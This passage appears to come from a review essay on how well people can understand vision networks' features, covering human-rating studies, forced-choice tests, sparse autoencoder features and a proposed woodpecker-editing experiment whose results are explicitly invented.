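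In the larger study, 15 annotators were shown icons, each with an abstract label and ten concrete words, such as "fire" and "face", that a language model had listed for the icon. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the label suited the icon and marked any words for things they couldn't see in it. As a control, the same 100 icons also appeared with random labels and word lists.

| Judgement | Original labels and words | Random labels and words |
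|---|---|---|
| Average relevance of the abstract label, out of 5 | 3.86 | 1.85 |
| Average number of the ten words missing from the icon | 0.68 | 8.36 |

The annotators clearly weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. The results support the image labels, which matters because Ding and colleagues used these labels to name the network's features. But the test didn't involve the vision transformer, so the figures would be the same for a network with random weights.

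Annotators' answers don't show how people recognise the concept. An annotator who sees an icon labelled "angry" can confirm that it contains a flame and suits the label, even if they would have recognised anger from the scowling face alone.

In the smaller but more relevant study, six people saw an icon, its label and concrete words attached to features with high MassFlow (a large share of the positive credit). They said whether and how each word helped to communicate the label. Among the word-label pairs on which most annotators agreed, 74.6 per cent had a specific relation, such as the word being a cue from the same situation, compared with 22.9 per cent when the researchers paired words with the wrong label.

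This shows that the names of the important features make sense for the concept, but the control doesn't test whether MassFlow distinguishes those features from others in the same icon. Designers choose an icon's contents to convey its concept, so nearly anything visible in an anger icon should suit "angry" better than it suits a random label. Words for low-MassFlow features in the same icons would have been a better comparison. The annotators also knew the concept beforehand, so they were explaining why a flame suits anger rather than using the flame to recognise it.

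## Can people tell what the network's important features represent?

People can understand what a feature represents without using it to recognise things themselves. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) includes a photograph of a barber shop that a network classified as a truck because a wrinkled curtain resembled a truck's side. Anyone can see the resemblance once somebody points it out, but people don't use it to recognise trucks.

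Conversely, people can rely on features they can't describe. Most people recognise a colleague's face at once but couldn't say which of its proportions set it apart. Daube and colleagues used thousands of ratings to work out which shape features their participants relied on, rather than asking them.

A test of understanding can therefore show whether people can interpret the features that an attribution method ranks highly, but not whether people and networks recognise things in the same way.

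### Feature visualisation and the forced-choice test

Researchers explain a hidden feature either with photographs that activate it strongly or with feature visualisation. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image to increase the feature's activation. Without restrictions, the result tends to look like noise to people. Researchers therefore suppress fine detail and randomly crop or disturb the image at each step, which favours patterns that still activate the feature after such changes. This makes the images easier to recognise, but it also means they depend partly on the restrictions researchers choose.

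Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much such images help. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

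The ten participants were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs as examples, 82 per cent with synthetic images, and close to chance (50 per cent) with no examples. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Accuracy dropped to 73 per cent for photographs and 64 per cent for synthetic images when participants saw only one strongly activating example and no weakly activating ones.

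Participants sometimes picked the correct photograph without understanding the channel. Four said that their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was more reliable than further thought, and Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had chosen correctly.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set people a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, covered a different square in each, and asked which copy still activated the channel more. People were right 67 per cent of the time with synthetic examples, about as often with example photographs, and 60 per cent of the time with no examples. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63 per cent of the time. The examples therefore added little to what people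 could guess from the picture.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the original test on 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't raise scores, and people scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network tested.

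They then made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by keeping the same examples but choosing the two new photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range. Even a small change, which took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile, greatly reduced accuracy when the examples were photographs and brought it close to chance when they were synthetic images. This fits Gale and colleagues' finding that the top pictures for the "monarch butterfly" unit were a poor guide to most of the others that activated it.

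### Right answers from uninformative examples

A more basic flaw in the forced-choice test is that participants can answer correctly without any idea of what the channel responds to. Suppose the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. A participant can get the answer right just by rejecting that photograph. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants hinted at this problem when they said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions.

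Weakly activating images usually reveal little about the feature. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, found that in the first layer of GoogLeNet, these images look roughly like the strongly activating images with the colours reversed. In later layers, the relationship seems arbitrary. People could learn to predict one set from the other only in the first layer.

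In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much the flaw matters. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range (ranked 25,000th out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the feature. If the test measured only understanding, accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent.

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with uninformative examples | Difference |
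|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

ResNet-50 ranks higher on the original scores, but ViT-B/32 ranks higher on the differences in the last column. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores on the test aren't comparable across networks, and the control supports this well.

The two networks are practically tied once we account for how much each could improve on its baseline. ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline, 60 per cent, was closer to 100. Dividing each difference by the room available gives 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, so the larger difference for ViT-B/32 doesn't show that it is easier to understand.

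People may also be able to pass the original test, at least for features in early layers, by choosing the photograph that looks more like the examples. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced the participants with a standard measure of how similar two images look. The measure's results agreed with people's for the early layers of ResNet-50.

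### Asking people to point and describe

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate, and compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned to classify labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad data and used as the basis for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

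The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on each network's final layer. To choose which ones to test, Colin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of each network and used gradient times activation to score how much each feature contributed to the classifier's predictions. They took one picture from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that contributed most to each prediction, excluding features active on more than 10 per cent of image patches. This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

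The earlier tests sampled units at random, so they may have included many that hardly affected any prediction. These features mattered to the added classifier, but a different application built on the same network might depend on other features.

Participants saw a synthetic visualisation of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heat map for each photograph. The heat maps came from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image to find the regions that keep the feature active.

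One task measured localizability, meaning how well people can predict where a feature will be active. They clicked on a new picture, and the score depended on the heat map's value at that point:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of the map's pixels with values no higher than the clicked pixel's value, and $p_\mu$ is the fraction with values no higher than the map's average. If a feature is active in one small region, so that 80 per cent of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel at the 95th percentile scores 0.875 and a click at the 40th percentile scores 0.25.

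A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking on a point of average activation, although Colin and colleagues describe it as chance. Clicking at random on this map would score 0.35 on average. The random score is lower for features active in a small region, so the scale slightly understates how well people do on them.

A bigger concern is that people may do well just by clicking on the main object, where many important features are likely to be. Colin and colleagues don't report how people score when they click without seeing the feature's examples, although this kind of control exposed the flaw in the older test.

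The other task measured semanticity, which is how well people can say what a feature represents. They wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways:

- Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active, according to CLIP's measure of similarity between text and images. Descriptions paired with images of other features averaged 0.19.
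- Agreement is how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature were, according to a language model.

A description can be plausible without being specific. For example, "dog" would match nine pictures of dogs' ears fairly well, so the scoring uses small crops rather than whole photographs.

### Six networks compared

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the attention checks. The table gives the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100.

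| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they represented, so confidence ratings don't reliably show whether people can recognize a feature.

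The semanticity results hold up well when the scoring model changes. CLIP supplied the plausibility score and was also one of the networks tested, but Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other image-and-text models. The two supervised networks scored highest and SigLIP scored lowest every time.

The localizability gap is less certain because the scoring treats a heat map as the correct answer. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heat maps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. CLIP and DINOv3 also overtook ViT-S.

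The choice of sparse autoencoder seems to matter less. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start. Only 50 to 84 per cent of the original features had a close match in the second set, but restricting the analysis to those features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points.

The study tested only the final layer, where the type of training may matter most. Supervised networks learn to separate named categories, so their final features may be easier to describe simply because they are closer to things that have names. Earlier layers or larger networks could give different results.

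### What goes with understandable features?

Colin and colleagues then looked for network properties that correlated with higher scores. The table shows the main correlations across the six networks.

| Property of the network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects and surfaces | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
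| Telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Relying on the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Matching people's fine similarity judgements (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Matching people's broad similarity judgements (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Locality of the features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

None of the correlations with performance was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that performance and interpretability are largely independent. I think this goes too far, because with only six networks a correlation has to be at least 0.81 in size to be significant, and all six correlations in the first two rows are moderately or strongly negative. The results show that better performance doesn't bring more understandable features in this group, but they don't rule out a trade-off.

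Locality is the strongest predictor of whether people can tell what a feature represents. It is the Hoyer index from the contribution analysis of Melander and colleagues, applied to the pixels of a feature's heat maps. It is high when the feature is active in a small part of the picture. People can more easily point to and name something in a small region than work out what the parts of a feature spread over half the picture have in common.

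Some of this relationship could come from the method, because the same kind of heat map determined locality, the correct place to click and the crops used for plausibility. Agreement is the best check because its scoring doesn't use heat maps, although participants did see them. The correlation between agreement and locality was still 0.82.

DINOv3 also fits the pattern. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored higher than DINOv2 on all three measures. But the two models differ in other ways, so a direct test would require training the same network with and without this encouragement.

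The other predictor is agreement with people about broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. A network that groups things as people do may have features that match familiar categories. This evidence is weaker, because correlations with a second set of broad judgements were only 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant. Colin and colleagues also calculated over 30 correlations, so one or two would probably have reached significance by chance.

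The row for image regions shows that networks that relied on the same regions as people didn't have noticeably more understandable features. Six networks are too few to settle whether the two are related, but the result is unsurprising because a network and a person can rely on different features within the same region.

### Replacing participants with a language model

Tests with people are expensive, so *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted an automatic test from research on language models. The test divides each picture into 16 squares, and one model captions each square. A language model reads the captions from five strongly activating pictures, along with the feature's activation in each square, and guesses what the feature represents. It then uses this guess to predict the feature's activations in ten new pictures. The score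 is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Sixteen people did a similar task for two features, which the language model had named "branches" and "water". The model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's across the 14 pictures in the main comparison, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The automatic score could therefore be anything from a good substitute for human judgement to a nearly useless one.

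Chiaburu and colleagues also scored sparse features from 27 combinations of network, dataset and autoencoder. The autoencoders reproduced at least 89 per cent of the variance in the activations, but the average automatic score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Another measure, meant to show whether each feature has a single meaning, didn't correlate with the automatic score. Captions lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor description of the picture rather than an obscure feature. Even so, accurate reconstruction isn't evidence that people will understand the features.

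### Exaggerating a feature in a particular picture

All these tests explain a feature by showing other images that activate it. Those images may not explain why it was active in the picture someone wants to understand, especially if the feature has several meanings. Feature accentuation starts from that picture instead of from noise and changes it to make

$$f\big(\tau(x)\big) - \lambda\,\big\|h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0))\big\|$$

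as large as possible. Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $x$ is the altered one, $f$ is the feature's activation, $h$ is the list of activations in an early layer, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The first term exaggerates the feature, and the second keeps the network's early response close to its response to the original. If $\lambda$ is too small, new patterns appear all over the picture. If it is too large, the picture hardly changes.

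The second term compares activations rather than pixels because faint stripes across the background would barely change the pixel values but strongly affect the early layers. Penalising changes in those layers confines the alterations to the parts of the picture that matter.

The method can still mislead by adding something that wasn't in the original picture. When *Feature Accentuation* applied it to a photograph of an iguana and the category "school bus", parts of a bus appeared, although nothing in the photograph had raised the score for that category. Showing the changes only where a heat map indicates that the feature was already present fixes this. The heat maps share one scale across many pictures, so a picture without the feature can show no change.

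The network also seems to process the altered pictures more normally than it does ordinary feature visualisations. For image categories, the altered pictures produced activations in most layers that correlated well with those for real photographs, while the correlations for ordinary visualisations were low. The altered pictures are therefore more likely to show what the network responds to in real photographs.

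In the human test, 298 people answered questions about 50 channels in GoogLeNet. For each channel, the researchers chose a picture that activated it strongly but differed from its top example. Participants then picked which of two new pictures activated the channel. Both new pictures were about equally similar to the chosen one, as measured by the network's activations.

| Explanation shown | Average accuracy | Channels for which it did best |
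|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| The channel's top photograph | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated picture | 58.4% | 22 |

(The last column adds up to more than 50, presumably because of ties.)

People without an explanation scored at chance, so this test doesn't have the older one's flaw. Accentuation beat the top photograph by only 2.5 points, though the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). For 17 of the 50 channels, people did at least as well with no explanation. Accentuation seems to help a little with the unusual cases its designers intended it for, but most people still couldn't reliably tell what these channels responded to.

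## How could a whole pathway be tested against human recognition?

Some of the studies described so far measured how much hidden features contribute to a prediction, and others changed features in pictures to see whether people used them. None traced a network's pathway and then changed the features along it to see whether people's recognition got worse. The experiment proposed here combines existing methods to do both. It uses a pair of similar birds as an example, and all the results for the birds are invented.

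### Two woodpeckers

The Downy Woodpecker and the Hairy Woodpecker are both black and white with a white stripe down the back, and males of both species have a red patch on the back of the head. FeederWatch's *Tricky Bird ID* guide explains how to tell them apart. A Downy's bill is about a third as long as its head, not counting the bill, while a Hairy's is about as long as its head. The Downy's white outer tail feathers usually have black bars, and in most of the eastern United States the Hairy's have none. Hairys of the Pacific race and in Newfoundland can have bars, so the photographs should come from the eastern United States. The Hairy is also much larger, but size is hard to judge from a photograph.

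Suppose a network names North American birds. In one of its pathways, a feature for small dark spots feeds a feature for barred tail feathers, which raises the Downy Woodpecker logit relative to the Hairy Woodpecker logit. In another, a feature for fine lines feeds a feature for back-feather texture. Do people who can tell the two woodpeckers apart rely on the same features?

### The same photographs and the same choice

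People and the network see the same photographs and choose between "Downy" and "Hairy". The target for attribution is the difference between the two logits, because that difference alone determines the network's probability when there are only two options.

The task also has to be hard enough that both the network and the people make mistakes. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend aiming for an accuracy of around 75 per cent and staying below 90. Smaller or dimmer photographs would lower skilled birdwatchers' accuracy into this range.

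The researcher uses one set of photographs to find the pathway and another to test it. A feature's measured contribution depends partly on which photographs are in the set, so the features that rank highest tend to look more important than they are. Muzellec and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping the 40 pictures for their human experiments out of their earlier analyses of networks.

A list of features taken only from the network's pathway would omit any that only people use. The researcher should therefore add field marks from the guide, such as bill length, even if they contribute little to the network's prediction.

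### Editing one feature by degrees

Experimenters need to edit each feature at several strengths, such as fading the tail bars by 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. If the bars matter, fading them more should usually have a larger effect. Using several strengths also lets experimenters compare people with a network that is more sensitive to the edits than they are.

Some evidence suggests that graded edits can change human recognition. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered animal photographs to raise the correct category's logit in a ResNet-50. They had trained this network to resist adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes designed to mislead it. People saw each picture for 17 milliseconds and chose from 16 kinds of animal. Their accuracy rose from 0.75 on the original photographs to 0.84 on the most strongly altered ones, and the gains levelled off as the changes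 grew.

The network used to design the edits affects whether they change people's answers. In a task with nine animal categories, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small changes designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 disrupted that network's answers but hardly affected people's. When they used a network trained to resist such changes, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category at the largest strength in the study's main range. A researcher who edited the woodpeckers with an ordinary network might conclude that people don't use a feature when in fact they couldn't see the edit.

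Both studies pushed pictures towards or away from whole categories, so they don't show that editing a single intermediate feature would work as well. *Feature Accentuation* can exaggerate one hidden feature in a photograph, and its $\lambda$ setting limits how far the picture changes. But for tail bars, ordinary photo editing is simpler and makes it clear which property has changed. It also tests whether the feature is named correctly, because a feature that detects tail bars should become less active as they fade.

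If the researcher uses a network to design the edits, the predictions should come from a second network of the same type, trained from a different random start. Otherwise the edits might depend on quirks of the first network. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with such a second network and found that people typically needed changes about twice as large to be disrupted equally often.

### Controls for visibility and activity

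Any visible change might distract people, so the experiment needs control edits that are just as noticeable but don't touch the features under test, such as a change to the bark beside the bird. The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how noticeable an edit is, so a separate group should compare the original and edited photographs and say whether they differ. The researcher can then adjust the bark edit until people detect it as often as they detect the faded bars.

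In a related control, Talbot and colleagues tested three ordinary enhancement tools, which adjust properties such as contrast and lighting. The tools changed the pixels more than the network-designed edits did but had no significant effect on people's accuracy.

The other control is a feature that is active but contributes little. The red patch on a male's head is ideal because it is conspicuous and both species have it, so a feature for it may be very active but should hardly affect the difference between the two logits. If removing the patch harmed people's recognition as much as fading the tail bars did, high contribution would be no better than high activation at identifying the features that matter to people.

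The researcher should also edit the photographs in both directions, fading the bars on Downys and adding bars to Hairys. If the researcher edited only Downys, and people tended to answer "Hairy" whenever a photograph looked odd, their errors would seem to be caused by the missing bars.

### Checking for side effects

Fading the bars could also change the network's features for feather texture or for the bill. If the attribution method is complete and the baseline is fixed, the changes in a layer's contributions add up to the change in the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference falls by 0.9, from 2.0 to 1.1, with 0.7 coming from the tail-bar feature and 0.2 from other features in the same layer. The side effect is then 0.2 out of 0.9, or about 22 per cent. The researcher can set a limit on side effects in advance and discard edits that exceed it.

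Side effects are a particular problem in vision transformers, because attention mixes information from different parts of the picture. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this in two versions of a bird classifier. One processed each part of the bird separately, and the other had ordinary attention. They replaced one part's tokens with those for the same part of a bird from the network's second-choice species:

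| Result of the replacement | Separate parts | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the other parts' contributions | 0% | 6.6% |
| Replaced part favours the new species | 64.7% | 11.3% |
| Replaced part still favours the original species | 3.1% | 86.3% |

The last row shows that replacing a part can fail to change the intended feature, which is a separate problem from side effects. With ordinary attention, the replaced part took in so much information from the rest of the bird that it usually still counted as evidence for the original species. The researcher therefore has to check both that the intended feature changed and that the others didn't.

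Automatic cropping can also interfere with the test. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part and let their system crop the photograph and find the parts again, the crop moved in 42 per cent of cases. The correlation between the contribution attributed to each part and the effect of removing it fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Keeping the original crop avoids this problem.

Researchers can't directly observe how much each feature contributes to a person's recognition of a bird, but they can ask a separate group to judge the bird's other properties before and after an edit. If people think the bill looks longer after the bars fade, the edit has changed more than the bars.

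### Predicting the network's change, then measuring people's

The researcher writes down the predicted changes in the network's probability before testing anyone. Each participant sees only one version of a photograph, so nobody can remember the bill from a clearer version. The table gives invented averages for Downy photographs.

| Edit | Logit difference | Network's probability of "Downy" | People's accuracy |
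|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Fade the tail bars | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Smooth the feather texture | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Lengthen the bill | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Remove the red patch | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Alter the bark | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With 1,000 answers for each version, the drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.02. With 100 answers, the standard error would be about 0.06, and the drop could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is larger because answers from the same person or about the same photograph tend to be alike. Resampling both the people and the photographs accounts for this.

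In the network, the researcher can also test the link between two features by fading the bars in the picture while holding the tail-bar feature at its original activation. If the network's probability then hardly changes, most of the effect of fading the bars must pass through that feature.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

The averages could hide differences between photographs, so the researcher should also correlate people's results with the network's across photographs. Human accuracy for each photograph is estimated from a limited number of answers, so it is noisy, and the noise lowers the correlation even if the underlying agreement is perfect.

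Muzellec and colleagues estimate the noise by randomly splitting the answers for each photograph into halves and correlating the two sets of accuracies. Suppose this correlation is $r = 0.47$. Each half has only half the data, so they use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full set:

$$\frac{2r}{1 + r} = \frac{0.94}{1.47} = 0.64$$

The highest correlation to expect, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A fixed network gives the same answer every time, so its reliability is 1. If the observed correlation is 0.40, the corrected value is

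$$\frac{0.40}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 1}} = \frac{0.40}{0.80} = 0.50$$

The correction also stretches the uncertainty. A confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.60 becomes one from 0.25 to 0.75.

A reliability of 1 is appropriate for a single trained network but not for a whole design, because retraining can change which photographs are difficult for a network. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) compared people with ResNet-50 on pictures with certain features suppressed. It estimated separate noise ceilings of 0.542 for people and 0.646 for the networks, so the networks were far from perfectly consistent with one another.

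For the woodpeckers, the researcher is interested in how much accuracy changes after an edit, and this change contains noise from both versions of the photograph. If the two sets of accuracies each have a reliability of 0.8, are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the changes is only $(0.8 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = 0.5$. The researcher should use this lower figure for the correction.

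### Agreement about individual mistakes

Another measure, error consistency, compares one person's answers with the network's, photograph by photograph. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, count how often two observers are both right or both wrong, then adjust for the agreement expected by chance. If one observer is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, the chance agreement is

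$$0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.74$$

If they actually agree in this sense on 83 per cent of photographs, their error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0.35$$

A value of 0 means that the two observers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same photographs. Because their accuracies differ, these two must disagree on at least 10 per cent of photographs, so the highest possible value is $(0.90 - 0.74)/0.26 = 0.62$. A network can therefore seem less like people just because it is better at the task.

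Klein and colleagues show that when half of a person's answers are right, error consistency equals the proportion of responses the network would have to copy from that person to produce the observed agreement, whatever the network's accuracy. But someone who is right half the time when choosing between two birds is guessing, so it is better here to aim for similar accuracies of about 75 per cent for the person and the network.

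Error consistency is also very noisy. For the example above, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.12 to 0.57 with 160 photographs and from 0.26 to 0.44 with 1,000. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer. They reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people and confirmed that people agreed more with one another than with the networks, but every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

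The edits would still be necessary even if consistency on unedited photographs were high, because the network could be using something quite different from what people use, such as the watermark on horse pictures in Daube and colleagues' example.

### How fitting can favour the wrong network

Giving each network feature the weight that best predicts people's answers would hide the most interesting result in the woodpecker example. The network relies heavily on feather texture, but smoothing the texture barely affected people. The fit would therefore give texture a weight near zero, and the weighted features would predict human accuracy well despite this difference.

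Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such fitting can identify the right network when the right network is known. For each of 20 networks, they fitted a linear transformation of its final features to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial answers that varied as much as people's, and fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch. The network that generated the answers should have predicted new ones best.

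It did so less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand training trials, less than 50 per cent with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP was often selected when another network had produced the data. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

This can happen because the transformation changes which pictures a network treats as similar. When a network needed large changes to match people, other networks tended to be better at predicting its answers. Less flexible fitting identified the right network more often but predicted human judgements less well. The exact percentages apply only to this task and these 20 networks, and in a real experiment the true "model" of human vision won't be among the candidates.

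A safer approach for the woodpeckers is to keep the network's weights and fit one number for people's overall sensitivity. Fading the bars lowers the network's log-odds by 0.9 and people's by 0.54 (their accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70), so people are 0.6 times as sensitive. Smoothing the texture lowers the network's log-odds by 1.0, so it should lower people's by 0.6 and reduce their accuracy to 0.69. Their actual accuracy is 0.79, so the prediction is wrong, as expected if people don't use texture. Before collecting data, the researcher can simulate participants who use different features and check that the analysis tells them apart.

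### Four possible outcomes

A feature "matters" here if editing it has a clearly larger effect than the control edits do. The invented results include all four combinations.

| Feature | Matters to | Simplest explanation | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail bars | Both | Both use the bars | The edit changed two properties, and each uses a different one |
| Feather texture | Network only | People don't use the texture | People couldn't see the edit, or had enough other evidence |
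| Bill length | People only | The network relies little on the bill | The edit failed to change the network's bill feature, or the network had enough other evidence |
| Red patch | Neither | The patch doesn't help to separate the species | The edit was too weak, or there were too few trials |

The first outcome is the strongest evidence for a shared feature, but it leaves some doubt about what the feature is. Fading the bars also makes the edge of the tail whiter overall, so people might count bars while the network responds to the average brightness. Rearranging the bars without changing the brightness would separate these possibilities.

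Redundancy complicates the second and third outcomes, just as it does for ablation. Someone who knows both field marks may lose little accuracy when the bars fade, because the bill is still visible. The researcher can test this by editing the bars and the bill separately and together. If the combined edit harms recognition much more than the two separate edits do in total, people were probably relying on each feature when the other was missing.

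"Neither" is the expected result for the red patch, but it would be surprising for a feature with a large contribution. In that case, the attribution might be wrong, or another feature might have compensated for it. A non-significant result isn't enough to establish "neither". The confidence interval also has to exclude any effect large enough to matter.

### Different people, different experience and different viewing times

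The average accuracy across participants may not describe any one of them. Suppose everyone starts at 0.80. If half the participants use the tail bars and fall to 0.60 when the bars fade, while the other half use the bill and stay at 0.80, the average falls to 0.70. It would also be 0.70 if everyone fell to 0.70. Each person therefore needs enough trials for a separate estimate, which requires a large collection of photographs because nobody should see the same bird twice.

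Expertise may also change which features people use. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* points out that most people without training in bird recognition wouldn't know the difference between similar species.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) found that people learned to tell such bird species apart better when a network's explanations highlighted the regions that distinguished them.

This is useful for teaching but would spoil a test of agreement, because the network would have shown people which features to use. Altered photographs could have the same effect. Talbot and colleagues trained novices to recognise four species of moth, and gave some of them early lessons that included easier photographs and network-enhanced features. That group later scored 0.60 on ordinary photographs, against 0.47 for a control group. Novices in the woodpecker experiment should therefore learn from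 unaltered photographs, with no feedback except the correct name. The researcher should analyse their results separately from those of experienced birdwatchers, who may have learned the bill rule from a guide.

Viewing time could also matter. Gaziv and colleagues found that their edits affected people about equally at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, but those edits changed the apparent category of the whole animal. Comparing a bill with a head may take longer. Testing both brief and unlimited viewing would show whether people use the bill at a glance or only when they have time to inspect it.

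### Why the order of processing remains untested

Even if people and the network respond alike to every edit, they might process the features in different orders. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that produce the same sorted list by different steps.

In the network, the spot feature comes before the tail-bar feature, and the researcher can hold one fixed while changing the other. With people, the researcher edits the picture itself, before any processing begins. People might detect spots and combine them into a barred tail, as the network does, or they might recognise the tail first and then look for bars on it. They would be less accurate with faded bars in either case, so to tell the two apart, a researcher would have to measure when each feature affects brain activity, and ideally disrupt one stage to see whether the next one changes.
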